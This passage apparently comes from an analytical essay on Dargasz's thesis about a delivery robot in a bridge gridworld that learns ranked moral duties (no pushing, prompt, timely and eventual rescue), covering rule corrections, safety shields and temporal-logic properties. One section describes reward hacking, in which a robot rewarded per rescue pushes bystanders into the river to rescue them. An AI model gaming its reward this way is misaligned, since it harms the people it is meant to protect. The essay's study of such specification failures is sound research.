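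Suppose the robot has no ranking of the two rules and picks the rule against pushing when it is directly in front of the person on the bridge. Its delivery policy might then move it one square to the left. From there, the quickest way to the drowning person is back to the right, which pushes nobody, so both rules become binding and the robot returns. It then has to choose at random again. Each step satisfies the obligation "no pushing or prompt rescue", but the person in the water is no closer to rescue.

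Repeated choices also make pushing more likely. If the person on the bridge stays where they are while the robot makes three random choices, the robot avoids pushing them only if it chooses not to push all three times, a 1 in 8 chance. Otherwise it pushes them into the river, sometimes after a delay that also slows the rescue. A designer could prevent this by having the robot keep its first choice until one of the labels changes.

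Jahn and colleagues replace the random choice by having a module for moral reasoning pass the options it cannot rank to the module that plans the agent's actions. Their example is an AI therapy assistant with rules to protect private information and to follow patients' wishes. When a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, the assistant keeps the location private and does nothing. An adviser then tells it to report foreseeable harm, and the assistant ranks this new rule above privacy. When a patient later makes a similar threat and asks it not to intervene, the duty to report conflicts with the duty to follow patients' wishes, and the assistant has no ranking for the two. The planning module can estimate how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time.

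That is better than a random choice, since those estimates are relevant to what the assistant should do. However, the planning module's choice may also depend on which option helps the assistant with its ordinary task. An agent could then settle its hardest moral conflicts by what suits that task, unless its designers limit the factors the module can use at this stage.

### What a correction does to the ranking

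A correction places the missed duty above every rule the agent was acting on, including rules that had nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose the robot has learned the rule against pushing, δ₁, but has no rule for prompt rescue. One person is on the bridge and another is drowning, and the robot heads away from the bridge to fetch its package. The judge returns (prompt rescue, *D*), so the robot adds a rescue rule, δ₂, and ranks it above δ₁. This case doesn't support that ranking, because the robot could have set off to rescue the person without pushing anybody.

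In Dargasz's example, the judge puts rescue first, so this accidental ranking would agree with the intended one. But another judge might put no pushing first. When the robot next faces a dilemma, it pushes someone, and this judge returns (no pushing, *B*). The robot now ranks δ₁ above δ₂ while still ranking δ₂ above δ₁, so its ranking contains a cycle even though the judge has been consistent.

Under the definitions, each rule now defeats the other, so neither is binding in any scenario, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. In every later dilemma of this kind, the robot recognises no duty and carries on with its delivery, even if this means pushing one person into the river and leaving the other to drown. Further corrections don't help, because they rank the missed duty above the rules the robot acted on, and it acted on none. The algorithm also has no step that removes a ranking.

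Baum and colleagues recognise that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem to future work. They planned to use a program as the judge in the first tests to keep feedback consistent, but this does not rule out the cycle above.

Groups can cause cycles too. Suppose three people act as the judge and decide by majority vote. One ranks duty *a* above *b* above *c*, another *b* above *c* above *a*, and the last *c* above *a* above *b*. Each person is consistent, but the majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. When the agent adds the rankings that follow from these three majority preferences, every duty outranks every other, so a conflict between even two of them leaves the agent with neither duty.

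Ranking the new rule above only the rules that conflicted with it would prevent the accidental rankings. The agent can already identify those rules because *W* lists the conflicts. The change would also stop minor duties from rising above serious ones. For example, suppose a robot crosses a flower bed to reach a drowning person when an equally short path runs beside the bed. It should learn to keep off flower beds, but under the present algorithm it would also learn that keeping off them takes priority over rescue.

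Dargasz states that a correction guarantees that the agent's reasoning will agree with it in all future situations with the same morally relevant facts. The cycle is one exception. Another can occur when any two of three duties can be fulfilled together, but not all three. Suppose a robot in a passage can stay still, move left or move right, and each of the duties *a*, *b* and *c* forbids a different one of these. If the robot fulfils *a* and *b* and the judge says that it should have fulfilled *c*, it ranks *c* above both. But a rule defeats another only if its conclusion alone excludes the other's, and *c* is compatible with *a* and with *b* taken separately. The scenario containing *a* and *b* is therefore still proper, and the robot will choose it again one time in three. This cannot happen in the basic bridge world, which has only two rules.

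### Which rescue duty the robot learns

The judge names the duty the robot missed, so its wording determines whether the robot learns prompt, timely or eventual rescue. The duty also determines when the judge can object. A judge of prompt rescue can object to the first step that causes a delay. On the small map, where a person drowns after fifteen steps and the rescue takes eight, a judge of timely rescue would have to let the robot waste seven steps before objecting.

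If the duty were to rescue someone eventually, the judge could never object while a rescue remained possible. It objects only to an action that cannot be part of any way of fulfilling the duty, and any action might be followed by a rescue. The robot could therefore ignore someone stuck in the water for thousands of steps without being corrected. To teach eventual rescue, a designer would have to write in the rule directly or have the judge give instructions before anything has gone wrong.

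### Learning from precedents, weights and demonstrations

The method of learning from single cases comes from Canavotto and Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), which models it on common-law precedent. When a court decides a case and gives a reason, it ranks that reason above the reasons in the case that favored the other side. Later decisions must be consistent with earlier rankings.

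Precedent avoids two of the problems with the bridge algorithm. A decision does not affect reasons that were on the same side, and no decision may create a cycle. Suppose one decision puts rescuing a drowning person above not pushing someone off the bridge. Someone who wants the opposite result in a later case must point to a relevant difference, such as that the person on the bridge cannot swim. The reason against pushing someone who cannot swim can then rank above rescue, while rescue still ranks above the ordinary reason against pushing. The bridge agent could learn the same exception if it had a label for people who cannot swim, but its algorithm does not require the judge to look for a difference before reversing an earlier correction. However, under precedent, a bad early decision continues to constrain later ones.

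In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit estimate numerical weights for reasons. They start from cases where an action is already known to be required, forbidden or permissible, and use a search procedure to look for weights that reproduce these verdicts. The resulting weights then give verdicts in new cases. The people who supply the cases don't have to say which reason was decisive.

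If weights are additive, several weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one. Suppose saving a drowning person has a weight of 5 and not pushing someone has a weight of 3. The robot should then push one person to carry out the rescue, but not two. In Horty's ranking, a rule ranked below rescue stays below it no matter how many similar rules there are.

Verdicts alone may not separate reasons that always occur together. In the standard bridge world, everyone in the water will drown without help, so "a person is in the water" and "a person is drowning" are true in the same states. If their combined weight has to be 5, the verdicts fit weights of 5 and 0 as well as 1 and 4. The difference would show only in a world where people get stuck in the water without drowning, and there the robot might wrongly give those people no weight.

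Adding weights also has a more general limitation. Keeling (2021) argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that an additive model can handle cases where either of two factors is enough to require an act, or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds of case. Default rules can express either pattern, because a designer can write a separate rule for each factor or a single rule that applies only when both are present.

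Some facts, like the threat behind a promise made at gunpoint, remove a reason without outweighing it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents an algorithm that extracts related facts from data. It looks for reasons that make a norm inapplicable and for further reasons that bring it back into force. The fixed-priority theory cannot directly represent either kind of reason.

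An agent can also learn norms by watching experts who follow them, as in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If the experts all take the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden, then learns its task by trial and error within these limits. In a simulated supermarket, this agent learned faster than agents using standard methods and violated no norms while learning. It can also form more general obligations, such as getting a basket and later paying, by comparing the experts' routes.

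Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action recorded as obligatory may simply have been the best one for the task. This would be a serious problem for the rescue duties. If experts always went straight to a drowning person, the robot would learn that prompt rescue is obligatory, even if the experts believed they only had to arrive in time and hurried to get back to their deliveries.

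## Turning an obligation into actions

A robot that has derived an obligation to get someone out of the water as fast as possible still has to decide which way to move. The obligation describes a whole course of action, but the robot chooses one step at a time, so it must work out which next steps fit the obligation.

### From a duty to the next step

Baum and colleagues identify a duty with the set of trajectories, or sequences of actions, that fulfil it from the current state. The first actions of these trajectories form a second set, written 𝒯₁(φ) for a duty φ. An action conforms to φ if it belongs to 𝒯₁(φ), meaning it could begin at least one way of fulfilling the duty. They assume that a programmer supplies this set for every duty and every state. In the agent built by Dargasz, neural networks learn the set instead, with different networks for moral goals and moral constraints.

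For a moral goal such as prompt rescue, Dargasz trains a separate policy with a reward for that goal alone. Dargasz optimises moral goals because an earlier rescue is morally better than a later one, so the robot should make its best effort. The reward does not have to reflect how important the goal is, since the ranking of the rules determines that.

The policy is deterministic, so it picks one action in each state, and Dargasz counts only that action as conforming to the goal:

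𝒯₁(φ) = {π(*s*)}

where π is the policy trained for φ and *s* is the current state.

This is stricter than the wording of the duty. In the earlier example of two equally short paths, one across a flower bed and one beside it, taking either path would be a prompt rescue. But if the policy happens to pick the path across the bed, only a step along that path conforms to the duty. The robot then registers a conflict between rescuing the person and keeping off flower beds, and if rescue ranks higher, it tramples the flowers unnecessarily. Under Baum and colleagues' definition, taking either path counts as a rescue, so the robot can take the one beside the bed.

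### Constraints and the shield

A moral constraint such as no pushing usually leaves several actions open. Dargasz calls an action safe for a constraint if the risk that it leads to a violation is low enough. When all the binding duties are constraints, the robot may continue its delivery, but only with actions that are safe for every one of them. These actions form the shield, which is the intersection of the safe sets:

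Shield = safe(φ₁) ∩ safe(φ₂) ∩ … ∩ safe(φₙ)

Suppose the robot is on the northern shore and someone is standing on the first square of the bridge, directly below it. If the robot's only binding duty is not to push anyone, the shield excludes only the move down. The robot may still move left, right or up, stay where it is, or pull someone out of the water.

A shield can either remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses (a pre-shield) or check the agent's choice afterwards (a post-shield). Dargasz uses a post-shield that receives a list of actions, ranked by usefulness for the delivery, and returns the highest-ranked safe one. A pre-shield would lead to the same action if the ranking stayed the same.

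To identify unsafe actions, Dargasz trained a network as an adversary that looks for the step most likely to push someone off the bridge. Each training episode lasted one step and started with the robot and the people in random positions. Training for the basic layout used 30,000 episodes. The shield blocks any action whose estimated risk is above 0.8. In the basic layout, it blocked exactly the steps onto an occupied bridge square. Most of the estimates for those steps were very close to 1, but one was only 0.84.

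The threshold is a moral choice as well as a technical one. If Dargasz had trained the network in the version where only half of collisions push someone in, its estimate for a collision would probably have settled near 0.5, and the shield would have let the robot walk into people.

The network also evaluates only the next step, and Dargasz acknowledges that a more cautious robot would have to plan further ahead. This limit rarely matters for the grid robot, which can stop at any moment, but a heavy delivery vehicle that needs two steps to brake would get the warning too late.

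### Why a binding goal needs no shield

Dargasz calls two duties, φ and ψ, conflicting in a state if no action conforms to both:

𝒯₁(φ) ∩ 𝒯₁(ψ) = ∅

In the bridge dilemma, only moving down conforms to the obligation of prompt rescue, but the obligation not to push forbids that move, so the robot adds ¬(φ ∧ ψ) to its background facts, *W*. Because the definition covers only the next step, the robot recognises the dilemma only when it is about to collide with someone. By then, a detour over another bridge may take too long.

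When a moral goal is binding, Dargasz's robot follows the policy for that goal without using the shield, even if a constraint is binding as well. Proposition 1 of the thesis justifies this. According to the proposition, if a proper scenario (a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept together as binding) contains a moral goal, the action chosen for that goal conforms to every other obligation in the scenario. The proof is by contradiction:

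1. Let φ be the moral goal and *a* the action that its policy picks, so that 𝒯₁(φ) = {*a*}.
2. Suppose that the same proper scenario contains another duty, ψ, to which *a* does not conform.
3. Then 𝒯₁(φ) and 𝒯₁(ψ) have no action in common. The duties conflict, so *W* contains ¬(φ ∧ ψ).
4. The scenario contains the rules for both duties. Together with *W*, the conclusion φ implies ¬ψ, and the conclusion ψ implies ¬φ, so both rules are conflicted.
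5. A conflicted rule is not binding, but a proper scenario contains only binding rules. The scenario is therefore not proper, which contradicts the assumption.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of conflict. Because the goal allows only one action, any other duty either allows that action too or shares no action with the goal. In the second case, the agent treats the two as conflicting and never accepts them together.

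The proposition therefore provides no evidence that the robot rescues people well. Even an untrained network would satisfy it, since any action the network picked would count as conforming to the goal. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time and only the duties in the chosen scenario. If the duty of prompt rescue has defeated the duty not to push, the proposition does not protect the person on the bridge.

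### False alarms and missed conflicts

Dargasz considers a case in which a person and an animal are drowning in different places and the robot has a duty to rescue each as quickly as possible. If the two rescues begin with steps in different directions, the duties conflict by definition, even if the robot has time to save both. This does little harm if the duty to the person ranks higher, because the robot rescues the person first and the duty to the animal becomes binding afterwards. If the duties are unranked, the robot chooses between them at random at every step and may move back and forth between the person and the animal.

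Finding a conflict here is defensible if the duties require prompt rescue, since the robot cannot reach both the person and the animal as fast as possible. It would be wrong if the duties required only timely rescue and the deadlines were distant, because the robot could fulfil one duty after the other. The error comes from allowing only one action per goal. Under Baum and colleagues' definition, a step towards the person could also begin a slower but still timely rescue of the animal, so the two duties would be compatible.

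However, their test can also miss a real conflict, because it checks only whether the duties share a first step. Suppose the robot stands midway between two people in the water. Rescuing either one takes three actions (two moves and a pull), and each person will drown unless the robot pulls them out within five actions. Rescuing both would take eight, so the robot can save only one. But after one step to the left, it still has time to rescue either the person on the left or, with no actions to spare, the person on the right. The two duties therefore share a first step, and the test finds no conflict.

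If the package has to go to the left, the robot takes that step. It must then step back at once to keep the second rescue possible, and it detects the conflict only when it is back where it started, with three actions left. The robot could detect the conflict from the start by checking whether any single trajectory fulfils both duties, but it would have to plan ahead instead of comparing two sets of next steps.

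Another gap appears with three duties, because Dargasz defines conflict only for pairs. Baum and colleagues define it for sets of any size. In the earlier example of the robot in a passage, three constraints each forbid a different one of its three actions, so their safe sets are {stay, left}, {left, right} and {stay, right}. Any two of these sets share an action, so there is no conflict under the pairwise definition, and the robot accepts all three constraints as binding. But no action is in all three sets, so the shield is empty and the robot may not even stay where it is.

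Under Baum and colleagues' definition, the robot would accept only two of the three duties. It would violate the third but could at least act.

The gap cannot arise when one of the binding duties is a moral goal. Every duty compatible with the goal must allow the goal's single action, so they all share that action. The gap affects only combinations of constraints, so it cannot arise in the basic bridge world, which has just one constraint.

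### When the reward does not match the duty

The robot learns to carry out its duties from rewards that a programmer wrote, and these rewards can encourage other behavior instead. An obvious reward for rescue would be one point for each person the robot pulls out. Dargasz did not test this but predicts that the robot would probably start pushing people in to rescue them.

A short calculation supports the prediction. Suppose the robot can rescue a drowning person with its eighth action. With a discount factor of 0.9, that rescue is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the robot instead uses its first action to push in a bystander and its second to pull them out, it earns 0.9 for the bystander and about 0.39 for the first person, whom it rescues two actions later. The total is about 1.29, so the robot does better by pushing the bystander in.

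Dargasz therefore gives the reward only when the last person leaves the water. In the example, going straight to the drowning person still earns 0.48, while pushing in the bystander first earns only 0.39. However, the formula requires only that somebody was in the water and nobody is there now, so the robot would also earn the reward when the last person drowns and the simulation removes them from the map. The program must have excluded this case, since the robot earned no reward for drownings in the tests.

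Even with this reward, the robot and the moral judge, the program that corrected it, disagreed about what its duties require.

| Duty | What the judge expected | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| No pushing | Stay off the bridge while someone is on it, and stop if already there | Avoid only the step that would push someone in |
| Prompt rescue | Take the shortest path to whoever fell in first | Empty the water as soon as possible, starting with the nearest person |

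The judge therefore objected to some actions that followed from the rules and ranking it had taught. Dargasz's program ignores such objections. This protects the ranking from needless changes, but the robot never learns what the judge required, because corrections change its rules and not the networks.

The two readings of "no pushing" also lead to different conflicts between duties. A rescue that requires entering the bridge conflicts with the judge's reading whenever anyone is on the bridge, but with the robot's reading only if the next step would push the person in. Two observers could therefore agree on every rule and still disagree about whether the robot faces a dilemma.

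Dargasz suggests either learning the reward from the judge's feedback as well or deriving it from a formal description of the duty. The first method would bring the robot's behaviour closer to what people expect. The second might produce better ways to fulfil the duty than people would think of, but people might not recognise the result as what they had asked for.

### Networks that depend on each other

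A shield can also prevent the robot from doing its ordinary job. Dargasz tested this on a map with two bridges, one of them blocked by a person who never moves. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, and it learned the shortest route, over the blocked bridge. With the shield switched on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and reached its destination in none of 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz instead trained the network with the shield on, the robot learned to use the other bridge. It then reached its destination in all 1,000 episodes without pushing anyone.

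When Dargasz moved the stationary person to the other bridge, this robot completed all 1,000 deliveries but pushed people into the water 438 times. The training data for the network that estimates risk had never included anyone on that bridge, so the network rated the crossing as safe. Nobody had needed rescuing beforehand, so no higher-ranked duty could justify the pushes. Retraining only the risk network stopped them, but the robot then completed just 586 deliveries because its delivery network still favoured the newly blocked bridge. After Dargasz retrained that network too, the robot completed every delivery without pushing anyone in.

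The rescue network had a similar weakness. After training on a map where a person falls in from the southern shore, the robot still went there when Dargasz moved the accident to one of the bridges. It earned the rescue reward only 99 times, although someone fell in during 396 of the 1,000 test episodes. A new rescue network, trained for 7,000 episodes on the changed map, solved the problem.

In both cases the robot's rules were correct and it followed them by its own definitions, so inspecting only its reasoning would have revealed nothing wrong. It counted a step towards the wrong place as prompt rescue because the rescue network had selected that step, and a step into a person as safe because the risk network had failed to detect the danger.

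### Action types that extend over time

GRACE, the later architecture by Jahn and colleagues, describes duties independently of the network that carries them out. It distinguishes three levels of action:

- A primitive action is something the agent can do directly, such as dialling a number.
- A macro action is a longer course of events, recorded as an alternating sequence of states and primitive actions.
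- A macro action type is a description that fits some macro actions and not others, such as "report a risk of self-harm".

Duties concern types of action. A therapist has a reason to respect a patient's privacy but no reason to utter one particular string of words. Recording states as well as actions helps when outcomes depend on chance. If a collision has a 50% chance of pushing someone in, the same moves can fulfil the duty not to push on one occasion and violate it on another.

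Jahn and colleagues propose writing action types in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. They do not apply this to the bridge, but a designer could express three of its duties in linear temporal logic:

- No pushing: □¬*pushed*, "it is always the case that the robot has pushed nobody".
- Timely rescue: ¬*drowned* U *out*, "the person does not drown before getting out, and does get out".
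- Eventual rescue: ◇*out*, "at some time the person is out".

Prompt rescue is harder to express because each of these formulas is true or false of a single course of events, and whether a rescue is "as fast as possible" also depends on the other courses open to the robot. A designer could write "within eight steps", but the right number would change with the robot's position.

In GRACE, one module derives the permitted action types and another proposes a primitive action. A third, the guard, checks whether the proposed action fits a permitted type. If it does not, the guard blocks the action and can request another. For example, if an AI therapy assistant proposes dialling a number to report a risk of self-harm, the guard can reject the call because the number does not belong to an emergency service. Dargasz's rescue policy has no such check, so it can head for the wrong part of the river.

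However, the guard's condition is too weak as written, because it only requires the action to accord with *some* permitted type. This makes sense when the types are alternatives, such as when the assistant may either report the danger or follow the patient's wish that it not intervene. But if the robot is bound both to push no one in and to rescue people in time, and it can do both, an action that fits only the rescue duty would pass even if it pushed someone in. The reasoning module could avoid this by joining compatible duties into a single type with "and", which would have the same effect as intersecting the sets in Dargasz's shield.

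Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to decide whether an action accords with a type when its outcome is uncertain. For example, a call to the right number may go unanswered. They suggest that the planning module could estimate the probability of success, and that the guard's check may also have to be probabilistic. Someone would then have to choose a probability threshold, as Dargasz did with 0.8. Jahn and colleagues have not yet decided which temporal logic to use, and the full implementation is still in development.

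A guard that examines one action at a time cannot enforce a duty to rescue someone eventually, because no single delay rules out a later rescue. The moral judge has the same problem. Enforcing the duty would require either a deadline or a policy that pursues the rescue, like the one in Dargasz's agent.

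## One rescue norm for three duties

At the end of the thesis, Dargasz argues that a robot guided only by the rule for prompt rescue recognises all three duties and acts to fulfil them. Because the robot gets people out of the water as fast as possible, it reduces the risk that anyone drowns, as timely rescue demands. It also goes to people who are stuck in the water but in no danger, so it leaves no one there forever, as eventual rescue demands.

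This conclusion combines a claim about behaviour, that every prompt rescue is also a timely and an eventual one, with a claim about reasoning, that the robot can derive all three obligations from a single rule. The robot should derive them this way only if the behavioural claim is true.

### An optimisation task, a safety property and a liveness property

Dargasz classifies prompt rescue as an optimisation task, timely rescue as a safety property and eventual rescue as a liveness property. The definitions of safety and liveness come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property *P* is a set of such sequences.

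- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can put the run back in *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite run has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

"Nobody ever drowns" is a safety property, because any run that violates it contains a step at which someone drowns, and nothing afterwards can undo that. In the version of the bridge world without drowning, eventual rescue is a liveness property, because the robot can still rescue a person however long it has left them in the water.

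How to classify eventual rescue depends on the environment, though. If people drown after fifteen steps, a failure to rescue someone becomes final at a definite moment, as a failure of timely rescue does. Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that requiring a response eventually is a classic case of liveness, while requiring it within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. Dargasz's tests also ended each episode after 100 steps, so even the rescue of a person who could not drown counted only if it happened by then.

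Taken literally, timely rescue also requires more than a safety property. "Get the person out before they drown" requires that the person not drown before being rescued and that a rescue eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider show that such "until" properties combine a safety property with a liveness property, and prove that every property is such a combination. Dargasz keeps only the safety half, "no person ever drowns". This makes no difference in the standard bridge world, because only a rescue can prevent a drowning. But if people could stay afloat indefinitely, a robot could satisfy the safety half without rescuing anyone. Designers of learning agents often state both halves. For example, one task in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) requires an agent to avoid bombs throughout and eventually reach a goal.

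A standing duty to rescue everyone who ever falls in is also a liveness property, but it lacks the stronger property that Alpern and Schneider discuss as "absolute liveness". A property is absolutely live if some run satisfies it and every such run still does after any finite sequence of events is added at the beginning. Getting one particular person out at some time meets this definition, but the standing duty doesn't, because a run in which nobody falls in no longer satisfies the duty if the added events include a fall and no rescue follows. This matters for training because *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) singles out absolute liveness as suitable for agents that learn continually instead of in separate episodes.

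Prompt rescue fits neither definition well because it concerns a quantity, the time until the rescue. The classic definitions cover only properties that a run either has or lacks, so Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) extended them to quantities in *Quantitative safety and liveness*. Knoks and Slavkovik draw a related distinction between good and bad, which come in degrees and depend on the alternatives, and right and wrong, which do neither. Prompt rescue mixes the two, since rescue time is a matter of degree but the norm counts anything short of the fastest possible rescue as a violation. For example, a rescue that takes nine actions violates the norm only if a faster one was possible.

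### Deriving three obligations from one rule

Dargasz's agent can store general knowledge in its background facts, *W*, including statements that one obligation implies another. Suppose a designer adds two such statements and the robot then accepts the rule for prompt rescue as binding. Its belief set will contain all three duties:

1. *W* contains "prompt rescue → timely rescue" and "prompt rescue → eventual rescue".
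2. The accepted scenario, *S*, has the conclusion "prompt rescue".
3. The belief set, Th(*W* ∪ Conc(*S*)), therefore contains "prompt rescue", "timely rescue" and "eventual rescue".

The robot can derive the other two duties from the rule for prompt rescue only with the added statements of general knowledge. Dargasz leaves these out of the worked bridge example, so even if the robot accepts the rule there, its belief set contains neither of the other duties.

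Even with the statements in place, the agent holds timely and eventual rescue only as beliefs, because it takes its obligations from the conclusions of its rules. A designer could let the agent treat implied duties as obligations too, but philosophers disagree about whether everything an obligation implies is also obligatory.

A false implication could stop the robot from rescuing anyone. Suppose two people are in the water and the robot can reach only one before they drown. If the robot has determined that it cannot rescue both in time, *W* contains "not timely rescue". Together with "prompt rescue → timely rescue", this implies "not prompt rescue". The rule for prompt rescue then conflicts with the background facts, so it is not binding, and the robot continues its delivery while both people drown. A designer should therefore add the implication only for situations where it is true.

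### One person and a predictable world

The implication is true in the simplest case, where one person is in the water, every action has a certain result, and it is possible to get the person out before they drown. Let *n* be the number of actions in the fastest rescue and *d* the number available before the person drowns. Some rescue takes at most *d* actions, so the fastest one does too, and *n* ≤ *d*. A prompt rescue is therefore timely, and it is also an eventual rescue because the person gets out.

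The robot does not need to know the deadline for this to work, because the fastest rescue meets every deadline that any rescue can meet. This strongly favours prompt rescue when the robot cannot see the countdown, as in Dargasz's tests. Discounting does no harm here either, since it makes the fastest rescue the most valuable. Someone ended up in the water in 631 of 1,000 test episodes on the map with one bridge, and the robot earned the rescue reward 631 times.

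Part of the argument still holds if drowning is random. If a person has the same chance *p* of drowning at each step, they survive *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the fastest rescue still gives them the best chance, but it doesn't guarantee that they survive. When Dargasz set *p* to 0.1 and started the robot in the dilemma on the bridge, it arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes. With *p* at 0.3, it arrived in time in 413. The robot followed its rescue policy every time, which by its own standard counts as a prompt rescue even in the episodes where the person drowned.

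### Two people in the water

When a second person is in the water, prompt rescue can fail even though timely rescue is possible. Suppose one person is three moves to the robot's left and can stay afloat for a long time. The other is four moves to its right and will drown after five time steps. Pulling a person out takes one further action.

The robot needs 3 + 7 = 10 moves to reach both places if it goes left first, and 4 + 7 = 11 if it goes right first. Acting "as fast as possible" therefore means going left first, but the person on the right will drown long before the robot gets there. By going right first, the robot could have pulled that person out with its fifth action and then rescued the other. So under prompt rescue, someone drowns whom timely rescue would have saved. This also breaches eventual rescue, because the robot can no longer rescue that person.

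Defining speed differently does not help, because going left first also achieves the first rescue sooner, after three moves instead of four, and reduces the two people's combined waiting time from 15 moves to 13.

A reward given only if everyone survived would favour going right, but the robot could act on that only if it could tell who would drown first. Dargasz hid the countdown, and the rescue network learned to start with the nearest person.

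The moral judge expected the robot to start with whoever fell in first, but no fixed order of this kind always saves everyone in time. The robot has to compare whole routes with the deadlines. In the example, the judge's order would save both people, and if everyone drowns after the same length of time, it also puts the person with the least time left first. But suppose one person is one move to the left and must be out within twelve actions, while another, who fell in earlier, is five moves to the right and must be out within nine. If the robot starts with the person who fell in earlier, it pulls them out with its sixth action and could pull out the other only with its thirteenth, which is too late. If it starts with the nearer person, it completes the rescues with its second and ninth actions and saves both.

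### Routes that depend on luck

Chance can separate the duties even when only one person needs help. Suppose the robot has two routes to someone who will drown at step 12. Route A always takes ten moves. Route B takes five moves with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 an obstacle stretches it to twenty. On average, route B is faster:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 moves

Yet a robot that takes route B loses one person in five, while a robot that takes route A loses nobody. Discounting does not correct the mistake. If the robot pulls the person out with the action after its last move, a rescue after *n* moves is worth γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, route A is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Route B is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47, even though a rescue that comes too late earns no reward. The robot gains more from arriving early in four cases out of five than it loses from a drowning in the fifth.

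Eventual rescue can fail in a similar way. Suppose a person is stuck in the water but cannot drown. The robot can walk twenty moves to a place where rescue is certain, or try from a crumbling ledge one move away, which works one time in five. If the attempt fails, the ledge gives way and nobody can ever reach the person again. Eventual rescue favours the long walk, since the person is in no danger and waiting only delays the rescue. But with γ at 0.9, the certain rescue is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the attempt from the ledge is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a robot that maximises this reward will choose the ledge.

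The ledge also shows that "as fast as possible" can mean different things when outcomes depend on chance. Four out of five attempts from the ledge never succeed, so the average rescue time there is infinite, and a robot that minimised average time would take the long walk. In the example with two routes, average time and discounted reward both favour the route that loses one person in five.

Much depends on the discount factor. Dargasz suggests 0.99 as a reasonable value for the delivery task but trained the networks with 0.9. The higher value reverses the robot's choice in both examples:

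| Situation | Option | Chance of rescue | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning at step 12 | Route A | 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Drowning at step 12 | Route B | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| No drowning | Certain rescue after 20 moves | 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| No drowning | Attempt from the ledge | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A designer can raise γ to 0.99 with little loss, because the robot still prefers the faster of two certain rescues. But at any value below 1, the robot will prefer some gambles to a certain rescue that is slow enough. At 0.99, it would choose the ledge if the certain rescue took more than 161 moves.

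A designer could instead state the duty in terms of probability. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness to systems that involve chance, and classifies "this happens eventually with probability at least 0.5" as a liveness property. The long walk satisfies a norm of this form, unlike the attempt from the ledge, but someone would still have to choose the probability.

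### What a strict norm costs

Prompt rescue implies the other rescue duties in the simple case because it allows so little. If 𝒯₁ is the set of first actions that could begin a way of fulfilling a duty, then for one person in a predictable world with time for a rescue:

𝒯₁(prompt rescue) ⊆ 𝒯₁(timely rescue) ⊆ 𝒯₁(eventual rescue)

The fewer actions a duty permits, the more likely it is to have none in common with another duty. Whenever timely rescue conflicts with no pushing, prompt rescue does too, but not the reverse. On the small map, for example, a robot at the northern end of the bridge has seven steps to spare if the person has just fallen in, so timely rescue lets it wait for someone to leave the bridge, while prompt rescue does not let it wait at all.

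This happened in Dargasz's tests on the small map, where the robot found a conflict between prompt rescue and no pushing in 44 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone into the water in all 44. The pushes were necessary only for the fastest rescue. Dargasz notes that the robot could have waited one step and still reached the drowning person in time.

The norm can also be too strict when nobody is drowning. In another test, a person was stuck in the water, and the robot went straight to them instead of taking a slightly longer path past its delivery address. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been morally permissible, and a duty of eventual rescue would certainly have allowed it.

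A different problem arises if the no-pushing norm ranks above prompt rescue. Suppose someone is standing on the bridge in front of the robot and refuses to move while another person is drowning. The no-pushing norm defeats prompt rescue, so the belief set contains "not prompt rescue". Nothing about timely or eventual rescue follows from that, even if *W* contains both implications, because an implication such as "if prompt rescue, then timely rescue" applies only when there is a prompt rescue. The robot therefore has no duty to the drowning person and returns to its delivery.

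Once the robot has stepped away from the bridge, its next move would no longer push anyone, so prompt rescue becomes binding again and the robot returns to the same spot. It can go back and forth until the person drowns, even if there was time to go round by another bridge. A robot with a separate duty of timely rescue could look for a way to reach the person in time without pushing anyone, and would find the other bridge. Prompt rescue can therefore replace the other two duties only as long as nothing defeats it.

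### Timely rescue on its own

Dargasz considers replacing the rule for prompt rescue with one for timely rescue: if a person is drowning, normally get them out before they drown. The robot could then wait for the bridge to clear whenever there was time, which would remove many conflicts with the rule against pushing.

This works only if the robot treats timely rescue as a set of permitted actions. Dargasz's agent gives each moral goal a policy that picks one action, so a policy for timely rescue might still pick the step that pushes someone, and the conflict would remain. A shield would be more suitable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one from a temporal logic formula. The shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step. For timely rescue, the list would include every action after which the robot could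 still reach the person in time. On the small map, the robot could stand still for all seven spare steps, after which the shield would allow only the fastest route. Each step away from the person would use up two spare steps, because it also makes the route longer.

Dargasz doubts that rescue is a constraint. Nobody would push people off the bridge if the robot were not there, so the robot can fulfill the duty not to push by avoiding certain steps. But people would drown without the robot, so it has to find and carry out a plan to prevent this. Few plans succeed, so the robot has to explore much more during training. "Nobody drowns" and "the robot pushes nobody" are both safety properties, but they require different methods.

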